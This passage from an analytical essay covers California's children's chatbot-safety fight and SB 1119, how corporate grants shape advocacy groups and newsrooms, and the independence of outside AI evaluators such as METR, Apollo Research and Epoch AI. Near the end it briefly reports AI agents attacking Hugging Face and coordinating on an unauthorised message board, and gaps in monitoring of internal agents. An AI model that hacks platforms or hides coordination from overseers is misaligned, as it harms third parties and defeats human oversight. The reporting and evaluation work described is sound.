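If Bennett is right that nobody else took part in the talks, the families suing OpenAI had no part in them, though they had the most at stake. Legislators were also absent. Bauer-Kahan welcomed the deal but said the legislature's role was unchanged, while Padilla wanted a public process open to everyone. He also objected to putting the rules in the state constitution, but Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have amended an ordinary statute. His worry about changing the law later still applied because of the two-thirds rule. California's default is even stricter, since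 legislators normally need voters' approval to amend an initiative, but an ordinary bill would have had neither restriction.

### The objections and the replies

On February 4, Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) sent legislators a list of eight objections. The strongest was that the measure defined "severe harm" too narrowly. Companies had to assess and reduce the risk of such harm, but the definition covered only significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. If a chatbot left a child severely depressed but physically unhurt, that would not have counted, although the measure had separate provisions on eating disorders and emotional dependence.

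Their objection to the enforcement rules was nearly as strong. Only the attorney general could enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct. Injured people could still sue over breaches of SB 243, but OpenAI's December initiative had already allowed that. Common Sense won new duties for companies but no new right for families to sue over them. It had sought triple damages and accepted roughly the terms OpenAI had offered before the talks began.

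Some of the other objections don't hold up as well:

- Bennett and colleagues wrote that the public could not see the results of safety audits. The full reports were confidential, but the measure required high-level summaries in a public registry.
- They wrote that a company had to warn parents only if it was certain that a child "will" suffer harm. The filed text required a warning when there was a "material risk" of it.
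- They read one clause as preventing class actions. The clause preserved individual suits under other state laws and conspicuously did not preserve class actions, so their reading is plausible, but the text never explicitly banned them.
- They argued that OpenAI was probably exempt from the privacy rules because it was a nonprofit. California and Delaware had already agreed to let it restructure.

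Common Sense also oversold the measure. It announced that chatbots would have to stop simulating romantic relationships with children, but the text covered romantic role-play only if it included sexually explicit content, told the child to engage in sexual conduct, or materially interfered with the child's real-world relationships.

In March the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, joined a coalition asking OpenAI to withdraw the initiative. The coalition mainly objected to a company writing its own rules. EPIC (2026) noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and the coalition wrote that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules". Outreach for the measure had also hurt OpenAI's case by not mentioning the company's funding.

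Common Sense's best reply was that it had written the measure and OpenAI had only later agreed to support it. If that is right, EPIC's objection applies mainly to what Common Sense deleted to get OpenAI's signature. When KQED asked about the February letter, Common Sense did not address the specific complaints, but said that no other state would have a stronger law on children and AI, whether voters or legislators approved the measure. Lehane described the measure as a model for other states. OpenAI did not comment on the letter in time for KQED's story.

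The two sides were partly comparing the measure with different legislation. It was a clear improvement on SB 243 on most points, but it looked like a poor bargain compared with AB 1064 or the bill Newsom had promised, and the two-thirds rule might have made that bargain permanent.

### The legislature takes over

Padilla introduced SB 1119 on February 17, and Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks worked on a parallel bill. Common Sense and OpenAI put their initiative on hold. By July 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the bill's supporters and opponents seemed to agree that the normal legislative process was a far better way to deal with the issue. Common Sense, CITED and Encode backed the bill, although Encode wanted it stronger. The committee did not list OpenAI as a supporter.

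The legislature passed the bill on August 31, and Newsom signed it on September 10 as "Adam's Law", named after Adam Raine. The table compares it with the three earlier texts.

| | AB 1064 (vetoed October 2025) | OpenAI's initiative (December 2025) | Merged initiative (January 2026) | SB 1119 (signed September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Act on actual knowledge until 2027, then reasonably determine that the user is not a child | None; some duties apply if the company knows the user is a child | Estimate age or use a signal from the device or app store; protective defaults if age is unknown | Use the state's age-signal system, or give every user the protections for children |
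| Limits on chatbot features | No companion chatbot for children if it could foreseeably cause listed harms | Break reminders every three hours; measures against sexual content | Measures against emotional dependence, claims to be human and some romantic role-play | Measures against any simulated romance; memory and push notifications off by default; two hours a day |
| Audits | None | None | Every year; full reports go to the attorney general | First by 2029 for existing chatbots, then every two years; attorney general gets a summary |
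| Who may sue | Attorney general and individuals | People injured by a violation | Attorney general only for the new duties; injured people for SB 243's | Public prosecutors, and children harmed by breaches of the main safety duties |
| Later changes by legislators | Simple majority | Two-thirds, and only to further its purposes | Two-thirds, and only to further its purposes | Simple majority |

SB 1119 addresses most of the February objections. Its definition of harm includes severe psychological harm, and children can sue for actual damages, though emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence and $15,000 for intentional violations. The law leaves remedies under other laws intact and has no two-thirds rule (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

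The initiative that EPIC wanted OpenAI to withdraw was stricter on audits than SB 1119. It would have required an audit every year, with the full report sent to the state. Under SB 1119, the attorney general must have a reason to request the full report, and companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from audits until 2032.

### Who gained leverage

The groups left out of the deal in January gained the most relative to where they started. They had no power over either party to the deal, but they could take their case to the legislature and deny the initiative the appearance of a consensus among child-safety advocates. By September they had the right to sue and the freedom to amend the law later, the two things they had most reason to want.

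OpenAI lost both of those points but still did reasonably well. SB 1119 has no equivalent of AB 1064's broad prohibition, or of the triple damages in Common Sense's original initiative. The lack of a two-thirds rule may even help OpenAI now, because a simple majority can loosen the law as easily as tighten it. In OpenAI's letter urging Newsom to sign the bill, O'Leary, the company's vice president for global policy, wrote that continued collaboration would provide opportunities to "improve key provisions".

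Common Sense got a law stronger than its January deal in most respects, but lost some of its allies' trust. The deal may also have given Common Sense leverage over OpenAI, which would have found it awkward to oppose a bill containing the age checks, audits and parental controls it had publicly endorsed. OpenAI backed SB 1119 on the day of the final votes, citing its work on the initiative as part of its record on youth safety.

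The initiative clearly influenced the wording of SB 1119, which defines a "child safety policy" in almost the same words. Both texts also bar chatbots from soliciting gifts "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". But California might have passed a similar law without the initiative, since Newsom had promised a bill three months before the merger. It is also unclear whether the objections killed the initiative. Steyer had said on the day of the announcement that he would prefer a quick legislative deal, and the cost of gathering signatures was another reason to stop.

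The late changes to SB 1119 are even harder to explain. Legislators amended it on August 17 and again on August 28, three days before the final votes, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Compared with the June version, the final bill requires audits every two years instead of every year and no longer explicitly provides for punitive damages. It also replaces a duty to notify parents within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm with a duty to act on a "credible and imminent" threat of suicide or self-harm, which a company can meet by connecting the child to a crisis line. Other changes made the bill stricter, including the rule against simulated romance.

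Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids AI Chatbot Safety* reported that it was unclear what role, if any, Altman played in the changes, and that a person familiar with the matter denied that he and Newsom had spoken directly that week. Trade associations had also attacked the audits and punitive damages. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that wanted a stronger bill overall, had recommended auditing every two years. If OpenAI's requests to the governor's office and the legislature from that August became public, they would show whether it asked for the changes or merely welcomed them.

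## Grants, and what they do to a group's voice

Common Sense Media could have walked away from its talks with OpenAI and carried on with its own campaign. A group that pays its staff out of a company's grant is in a weaker position, even if the company never asks for anything.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik gave the standard account of this weakness, known as resource dependence theory, in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Organisations need outside resources to survive, so whoever controls those resources can influence them. The influence is stronger when the organisation needs the resource badly, when the supplier can decide freely who gets it, and when few others supply it.

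### How a grant creates dependence

If an advocacy group spends $2 million a year and gets $600,000 of it from one AI company, losing that 30% of its budget could mean laying off nearly a third of the staff. If the group could raise half the money from other donors within a year, the remaining shortfall would be $300,000.

Now suppose the director thinks that a harsh report on the company would raise the chance of losing the grant by 20 percentage points. The expected cost of publishing is

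$$0.2 \times (1 - 0.5) \times \$600{,}000 = \$60{,}000$$

which is 3% of a year's budget. If the company supplied only 5% of the budget, the same sum would come to $10,000, and the director could probably ignore it.

The length of the grant also matters. If the company has committed the money for five years and cannot cancel, the group can criticize it in the first year without risking its funding until renewal. With a one-year grant, the director has to weigh that risk every year. But groups rely on longer grants to hire people and sign leases, which makes the eventual loss more painful.

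A company's grant can influence what a group publishes without the company threatening anyone. The group's director might investigate a different developer first, or cut a paragraph that seems needlessly provocative, and sincerely believe that these were editorial decisions. Outsiders have no way to count the reports the group decided not to write.

### Evidence from federal rulemaking

The best evidence on how grants affect what groups say comes from outside AI. US federal agencies generally have to publish proposed rules, then invite and consider comments before finalising them. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) compares the comments large companies submitted between 2003 and 2016 with those submitted by nonprofits they funded.

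To match grants to comments, the researchers started with 1,397 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 and found charitable foundations for 532 of them. A foundation must list its grants above $5,000 on a public tax form, but the form omits the recipient's tax number, so the researchers matched recipients to a master list of nonprofits by name, city and state. They also wrote software to identify which organisation sent each comment. This left about 16,000 comments from 892 companies and 52,000 from 11,002 nonprofits that had received at least one grant.

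Researchers found that nonprofits tend to comment on the same rules as their recent donors. Each year, only 0.175% of possible company-nonprofit pairs commented on the same rule. A donation in the same year or the year before raised that share by 0.133 percentage points, or 76%.

The 76% figure already allows for the interest in health rules that drug companies share with the health charities they fund, because it compares each pair with itself in other years. The increase fell to 46% in a stricter test that also allowed for years when a company or nonprofit was unusually active. In that test, donations made the year after a comment showed no such link, so a general overlap of interests is unlikely to explain the result.

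They also found that grantees used language closer to their donors'. They compared the words in each pair of comments, giving more weight to rare words. After a recent donation, the two comments were more alike than usual for that pair by 6.1% of a standard deviation. This effect is small, and the evidence for it is fairly weak because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

Similar words can express opposite views, so the researchers also scored how negative each comment was. Recent grantees were no more likely than other nonprofits to match the donor's tone or to differ from it. The test therefore rules out systematic disagreement but doesn't show that grantees moved towards their donors' position.

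Agencies publish a discussion of the comments alongside each final rule. The third finding is that this discussion was closer to a company's own comment, by about 16% of a standard deviation, if one of the company's recent grantees had also commented. Agencies that often name commenters cited a company 33% more often if a grantee had commented. These comparisons were between companies commenting on the same rule, and controlling for what each company spent on lobbying the agency barely changed the results. However, the researchers compared comments with the agency's discussion and not with the legal text, so a company might have got more attention without getting the rule it wanted.

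### Changing views or amplifying them

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. In the worse one, which they call "comments-for-sale", nonprofits change what they say to please a donor. In the milder one, the company finds nonprofits that already agree with it and funds them to speak up. The timing of the grants can't show which explanation is right, because a company could wait to donate until a rule came up on which it and a nonprofit already agreed.

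In some cases, a group appears to have sold its position to a funder. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to a paediatric dentists' association, which went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". The Florida conference of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light and filed comments copied from the utility's lobbying materials. Peabody Coal stopped funding the NAACP's St Louis branch after it criticised coal to the Environmental Protection Agency. These cases became public because they were embarrassing, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

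Influence can also run from the nonprofit to the company. Bank of America gave the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for lending to communities of color, $150,000 in 2010, and the next year both objected to a proposed mortgage rule. In Chicago Booth Review's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier*, Greenlining said it sees similarities between banks' comments and its own recommendations as a sign that its advocacy is working. Measuring how similar the language is doesn't show which side influenced the other.

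Grants can mislead regulators even if they change no group's position. Suppose ten nonprofits have a view on a rule, five on the company's side and five against, but only two on each side can afford to comment. If the company pays for its other three supporters to comment, the regulator hears from five groups in favour and two against, so an even split looks like a large majority.

Neither explanation covers the director who decides against publishing. Bertrand and colleagues argue that their results may help rule out "hush money" as the explanation for the pattern, partly because the donations tend to go to expert groups that then comment. But they could study only comments that someone filed. They also had no data on companies' direct gifts or executives' personal ones, and much of the money in AI comes that way. On the other hand, donations seemed to have less effect on whether research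 and policy groups commented, though this result was marginal at best. Many AI nonprofits are groups of that kind.

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That is 2.5 times what companies' political action committees contribute and 35% of what they spend on federal lobbying.

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2019) set out the reasoning in an earlier draft. Corporate foundations gave more to charities in a congressional district when its representative joined committees that mattered to the company, and less when the representative left Congress. PAC donations followed the same pattern. For each 1% increase in the issues that a representative's committees shared with the company, PAC donations rose by 0.636% and charitable giving by 0.042%. If the political part of charitable giving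 responds as strongly as PAC donations do, and the rest doesn't respond at all, the political share is

$$\frac{0.042}{0.636} \approx 6.6\%$$

The published version revised this estimate to 6.3%. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a committee seat raises the value of PAC money and charity to the company equally. If it raises the value of PAC money twice as much, the draft's estimate doubles to 13.2%. The estimate also counts only giving that tracks a politician's importance, so it doesn't measure the share of grants that buy a nonprofit's support.

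### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave away $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling very capable AI, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In March 2026 the foundation promised to give at least $1 billion within a year, about 130 times as much.

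The foundation has close ties to the company. It owned 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion that March, and WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that its board still controls the business. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the foundation's grants for "AI resilience", which include work on making models safer. Safety researchers who apply will be asking one of the company's founders to fund research on problems that its products may cause.

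Most of the OpenAI Foundation's recipients so far are community groups. Its People-First AI Fund gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits in December 2025 and another $9.5 million later, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). In October 2026 it gave $50 million to 163 more. The main grants were unrestricted, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) states that recipients may use any AI tool or none. These generous terms prevent OpenAI from using the grants to force its products on people, but a group can still worry about losing an unrestricted grant.

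Some recipients become much more dependent on a grant than others. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the first open round was limited to nonprofits with budgets between $500,000 and $10 million. The average grant was about $195,000, or 39% of the smallest eligible budget and 2% of the largest, although the smallest groups may well have received less than the average. About 3,000 organisations applied and one in 14 succeeded. Some rejected applicants also had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because the fund reopened in 2026.

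Few of the first recipients specialise in technology. They include journalism organisations and dance companies, which would rarely have criticised OpenAI anyway. If they were politically useful, it would be because they are varied. Geoffrey Lorenz, a political scientist at the University of Nebraska, studied bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014 and found that committees were more likely to take up those whose supporters came from a wide range of interests. The number of groups on a side made no difference. Supporters of AT&T's proposed merger with T-Mobile included a homeless shelter in Louisiana that AT&T's foundation had funded five months before the merger was announced.

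There is no good evidence that OpenAI has used its grantees like this. But the timing was convenient for the company, which promised the $50 million in July 2025, while it was negotiating with state regulators over its restructuring, and completed that deal in October. OpenAI (2025) instead attributed the fund to feedback from listening sessions with more than 100 organisations. Anyone could check this with Bertrand's method, by matching the published list of grantees against letters and testimony on AI bills before and after each round of grants.

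### The teachers' academy

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) is a better test because it spoke publicly about AI before and after it took companies' money. Its National Academy for AI Instruction, announced in July 2025, aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years. Microsoft promised $12.5 million, and Anthropic promised $500,000, far less than the $40 million it has given Public First Action. OpenAI promised the rest, $8 million in cash and $2 million in technical help, according to its *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025).

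Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, said that the union approached the companies and that nobody else was offering to help. According to Castanet's *Big Tech is paying millions to train teachers on AI*, teachers design and lead the training, sessions use several companies' tools, and the union owns the materials. The National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, received a $325,000 grant from Microsoft on similar terms.

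Those sums are small for the AFT itself, which can also rely on dues. Spread over five years and 1.8 million members, $23 million comes to about $2.60 per member a year. The academy depends far more on the three companies, which supplied all of the announced $23 million, with 54% coming from Microsoft alone.

The union became more critical after the grant. In May 2026, besides its proposed ban on AI tools for elementary pupils, it called for a tax on big technology companies and for federal teacher training developed independently of AI developers. Weingarten also said the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the academy's curriculum (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). Four months later, the union asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for an investigation into the risks that the AI industry's debts pose to members' pensions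 (AFT, 2026).

The money may still have softened the AFT's criticism. Weingarten said in May that she was not calling for a ban on AI, but she may never have wanted one.

Critics of the academy can argue that the companies benefit even while the union attacks them, because the training introduces teachers to their products. This is a better argument than the claim that the companies bought the union's silence. Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney, in *An Uncomfortable Union*, compare the academy to Philip Morris funding courses on nicotine addiction. At one workshop in San Antonio, about 50 teachers made lesson plans with ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two tools built for schools. One first-grade teacher left planning to make illustrated flashcards with AI.

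In September 2026 the union also got a commitment from Microsoft, its largest donor, to a privacy and safety standard that school districts can write into their contracts. The standard bans companion chatbots for students and bars Microsoft from training models on student data, except for specific safety purposes. Schools can seek damages for violations, according to the AFT. In May Weingarten had said the companies were slow to accept such standards because they would have to change their products.

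*Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reported that the other two donors had not signed by September, although Anthropic said it was working with the union on the terms. The agreement also lets Microsoft use data on how people use its tools to "improve products" once it has removed identifying details. Josh Golin, head of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Common Dreams that the agreement "places an unfair burden on schools" and that Congress and the states should have set rules for the whole industry.

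Microsoft's formal counterparty was, oddly, the academy, which gets most of its money from Microsoft. That matters less than it might, because districts enforce the terms through their own contracts and don't have to wait for the academy to complain. The grant may have helped by keeping the two sides in regular contact, but Microsoft sells heavily to schools and might have signed anyway to reassure them.

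### Money for critics

Critics of AI companies depend on donors too, and some of those donors have a stake in a rival company. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Some of that money is likely to go to AI safety groups. The public rarely learns who a charity's individual donors are, so a safety group could come to rely on Anthropic's employees without outsiders knowing, and its criticism of OpenAI would then deserve as much skepticism as a union's praise for Microsoft.

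Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI safety work. It manages the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested early in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Few other foundations spend heavily on AI safety, so a group that lost Coefficient Giving's support could struggle to replace it. Resource dependence theory therefore suggests that safety groups would be more cautious about offending Coefficient Giving than the AFT is about offending Microsoft.

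The foundation also pays for people who work elsewhere. Politico reported in 2023 that the foundation had "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which funded fellows working on AI in Democratic Senate offices. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism similarly places early-career reporters in newsrooms and pays them. Tani (2025) reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that Tarbell fellows have worked at Time, Bloomberg, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times. Tarbell's donors include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

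In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, had helped to fund the reporter. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the funding, and NBC added a disclosure. OpenAI was right that readers should have been told from the start, though nothing suggests that the story was wrong.

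Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, told Tani that the center keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and the fellows' work, and that OpenAI was attacking the reporting instead of answering it. Naina Bajekal of Coefficient Giving said the foundation had "no involvement in coverage decisions". People familiar with the arrangements at three host companies said fellows answered to editors there. Tani noted that some fellows had written positively about AI and some had criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic.

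These replies deal with the crudest kind of influence, a donor dictating a story. Tarbell's donors don't need to do that. Paying for reporters who cover AI gets more AI stories written, and an organisation set up to hold AI companies to account will probably attract applicants who think that job is important. This is close to the milder explanation in *Hall of Mirrors*, where the money changes who gets heard and not what anyone believes. NBC hardly depends on one fellow's salary, but a small newsroom might.

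In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism, with $25 million in cash given to newsrooms over the last few years. Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica, says this is many times what Microsoft or Google had given, and that Anthropic had given nothing. He discloses that two of the organisations that pass on OpenAI's money, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, are occasional clients of his. He wants newsrooms to be clear-eyed about the source of the money but opposes vetting donors by their politics, partly because turning some away would seem to endorse the rest.

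Tarbell's money goes directly to coverage of AI, so a conflict of interest is more likely in any given story than with OpenAI's grants, which are spread over general newsroom costs and training in AI tools. This makes a conflict involving OpenAI harder to spot, and a local paper that relies on its grants may cover the company less.

### Safeguards

One safeguard is to limit how much of a group's money can come from one donor. US tax law already does this loosely. To avoid being treated as a private foundation, a charity that relies on donations must normally get at least a third of its support from the public, and gifts from any one donor count towards that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support. A charity can still get more than half its money from one company if enough other people give. Gifts from most other public charities count in full, so a company's money can also arrive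 through an intermediary.

With a stricter cap of, say, 10% of a group's budget from any one donor, the group would risk much less money by criticising a single donor. The cap would help less if five AI developers each gave 10%. The group could safely criticise one of them, but it would risk half its budget by backing a law that all five opposed. A cap works better if it covers the industry's combined funding.

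Publishing the terms of grants is a cheaper remedy, and Bertrand and colleagues argue that disclosure would reduce the harm, according to Chicago Booth Review. The disclosure has to appear where people will see it, such as in the comment or news story. Corporate foundations' grants were already public in tax forms, but five economists needed custom software to connect them to the comments. The useful details are those that affect how much a group depends on a donor, including the donor's share of the budget, the renewal date and whether the donor can cancel early.

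Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns on AI, takes no money from companies or governments, and some evaluators won't accept payment from the developers they test. World Health Organization guidelines on tobacco go further, recommending that governments "denormalize" activities the industry presents as socially responsible and regulate them as far as possible.

Groups that refuse companies' money give up funding that is hard to replace. The AFT took the money because it saw no other way to train teachers on that scale, and the federal programme it later proposed would need funding from Congress. A group can also easily refuse a company's money while accepting money from its owners. To be consistent, an AI safety group that refused Anthropic's money would also have to turn down the company's employees and shareholders, who may be among the people most willing to fund it.

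## Access to models, and the independence of outside evaluators

METR, the nonprofit that measured an early version of Claude Mythos, takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the companies building the most advanced models. But it still depends on those companies, because it can't study an unreleased model unless they give it access.

The developer gives the evaluator access to a model the public can't use, and sometimes to internal records. In return, it gets a judgment that outsiders will believe more readily than its own. The evaluator also learns things it could not learn elsewhere, so it has a strong reason to want to come back, but the developer can usually release its model without a review.

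Suppose 30 of every 100 new models have a serious flaw, and an honest evaluator finds 24 of them. It gives the other 76 models a clean report, including the six flawed ones it missed, so a model with a clean report has about an 8% chance of a serious flaw, compared with 30% for new models overall. Now suppose the evaluator goes easy on developers to keep its access and reports only 12 of the flawed models. It then clears 88 models, 18 of them flawed, so a model with a clean report has about a 20% chance of a serious flaw. A developer that punishes honest evaluators therefore makes evaluators' approval worth less, at least once people notice.

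A veto instead hides flawed models among unreviewed ones. If the evaluator is honest but the developer can suppress bad reports, clean reports are as reliable as before, and the 24 bad ones disappear. Suppose another 100 models were never reviewed, and 30 of those are flawed. The public then sees 124 models without a report, 54 of them flawed. A model that the evaluator knows is flawed appears to the public to have a 44% chance of a flaw. Announcing every review when it starts would fix this, because people would know what a missing report meant.

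### The terms that decide who has leverage

If the developer pays, the evaluator can lose income as well as access. Free use of the developer's models, usually as credits, is less obvious than payment but can be worth a lot. METR's August 2026 investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *In The News*. METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

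What an evaluator can find depends on the length and depth of its access. A few days with a finished model might reveal what it can do, but not how the company uses it or how closely staff watch it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in those months in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, along with the raw reasoning the models write while working. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. Separately, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR got this deeper access because an Anthropic employee initiated the project, not because it had a standing right to it.

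METR sorts information into six levels of secrecy, and its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) lists relationships with developers as one kind of information it sorts. An evaluator needs rules like these to get access at all, but besides protecting trade secrets, they can leave the public unaware that a review is taking place.

AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, has shown that technical means can enforce some of the secrecy. It tested Google's Gemini without seeing the model's weights, on prompts that Google could not read. Both sides approved the code in advance, and the hardware proved that it was running that code. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results. This arrangement stops a developer from training its model on the test questions. But AVERI gave Google a confidential report and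 published no safety score, so the public learned little about Gemini, only that the method worked.

The evaluator's right to publish and the developer's right to see or block a draft matter most for accountability. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* described METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as pilots without formal access commitments. Some later agreements required METR to submit reports to the company for approval.

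The 2026 pilot was more independent. No company could veto the public report. METR sent the companies a draft only a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response to their comments. But each company could remove or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also leave without explanation before approving what METR could disclose about it, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left.

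METR was unusually frank about how the relationship affected its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Any careful author would drop such a claim, but the concern is that METR might have kept an equally weak one if it had been flattering. One reader of the report commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

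That is usually right, but an evaluator probably has the most leverage just after an accident. After the Hugging Face incident, few people would have taken OpenAI's word for what had happened, so OpenAI needed an outside account.

### What evaluators allow themselves

METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, have taken opposite views on payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid a fair market price, as in more established industries. The table compares both with Epoch AI, a research group that builds tests of AI ability.

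| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from developers | None; also refuses donations from frontier developers' staff | Generally asks for market rates, never dependent on the result; no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates | Takes commissions; OpenAI paid for its FrontierMath benchmark |
| Free credits | Accepts a significant amount for evaluations, research and engineering | Its published norms do not mention them | Its promises after FrontierMath do not cover them |
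| Publication | In the 2026 pilot, companies could remove their own non-public information but not block the report | Starts every project at its highest level of secrecy, then decides what to release; refuses work that would misrepresent its results | Promised in 2025 to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data |
| Other safeguards | Discloses conflicts of interest that it can't remove | Staff with a financial interest in a company do not evaluate it | Does no lobbying |

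METR's policy is stricter, but it is also expensive. Barnes explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete on pay with the leading AI companies for staff. METR's policy used to allow some donations from those companies' employees but now forbids them. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Many of them care about AI risk, which could influence what METR chooses to study, but this bias is less likely than a developer's to make METR lenient.

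Apollo's rules bar fees that depend on a good result, but they don't stop a developer from hiring a different evaluator next time. Apollo has also become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal purpose of benefiting the public, and it sells monitoring tools for AI agents. Apollo says it is prioritising customers at the frontier of developing or using such agents, so some of its customers may be companies it evaluates. Its rule against other income from those companies names grants and investments but not sales. A developer might reasonably see a contract for monitoring software as a reason for Apollo to stay friendly, whether or not Apollo sees it that way.

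Epoch AI's *Support Us* says the organization does no lobbying and takes no side on AI policy. This keeps it out of most fights over bills but did not prevent a serious conflict of interest in 2024.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch released FrontierMath, a collection of hundreds of original mathematics problems to which more than 60 mathematicians contributed. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch kept nearly all the problems secret because a model that had trained on them could score well without being any better at mathematics.

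On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch revised its paper at about the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support. In January 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong pointed out that many contributors had not known about the funding. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly did not know that OpenAI would have exclusive access to the benchmark. Most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

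Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied on LessWrong that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of o3's launch. Epoch had told some contributors, but not all, that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company. Besiroglu wrote that "we should have negotiated harder". OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions, and only a verbal agreement prohibited it from training on them.

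Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they agreed to take part. This gave mathematicians some leverage, since Epoch can't build a benchmark like this without them and they can now refuse. Epoch also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so that it could check whether a model did suspiciously better on the rest.

The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had given its version much more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But when OpenAI announced the higher score, almost nobody outside the company knew that it had paid for the test and held most of the answers. That made an innocent explanation harder to believe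 by April, which was bad for OpenAI too.

### The reviews of 2026

METR has criticised companies that gave it access. In May 2026 it reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report about AI speeding up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR judged a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

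The terms of the review still left Anthropic with considerable control. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the report relied heavily on internal evidence that the public could not see, and METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects with Anthropic, so its knowledge depended partly on their wider relationship.

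The criticism did not end the relationship. METR later published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. This is encouraging, but Anthropic was an easy case. It was publicly campaigning for laws that would require outside evaluation, so dropping an evaluator for doing its job would have been embarrassing.

Before METR's August investigation at OpenAI, people had believed that one or two agents were responsible for the Hugging Face incident. METR found that roughly 700 had directly attacked the platform over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI, which published its own report alongside METR's, had paid for the credits and allowed the access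 for the investigation, yet the findings made the incident look far worse. In October, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that outside testers had found gaps in how the company watched its own agents. OpenAI described its wider monitoring coverage that month in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

All of these reviews took place because a company agreed to them. They are good evidence that METR will publish unwelcome findings about companies that give it access, but they can't show what it would have found at companies that didn't.

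### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

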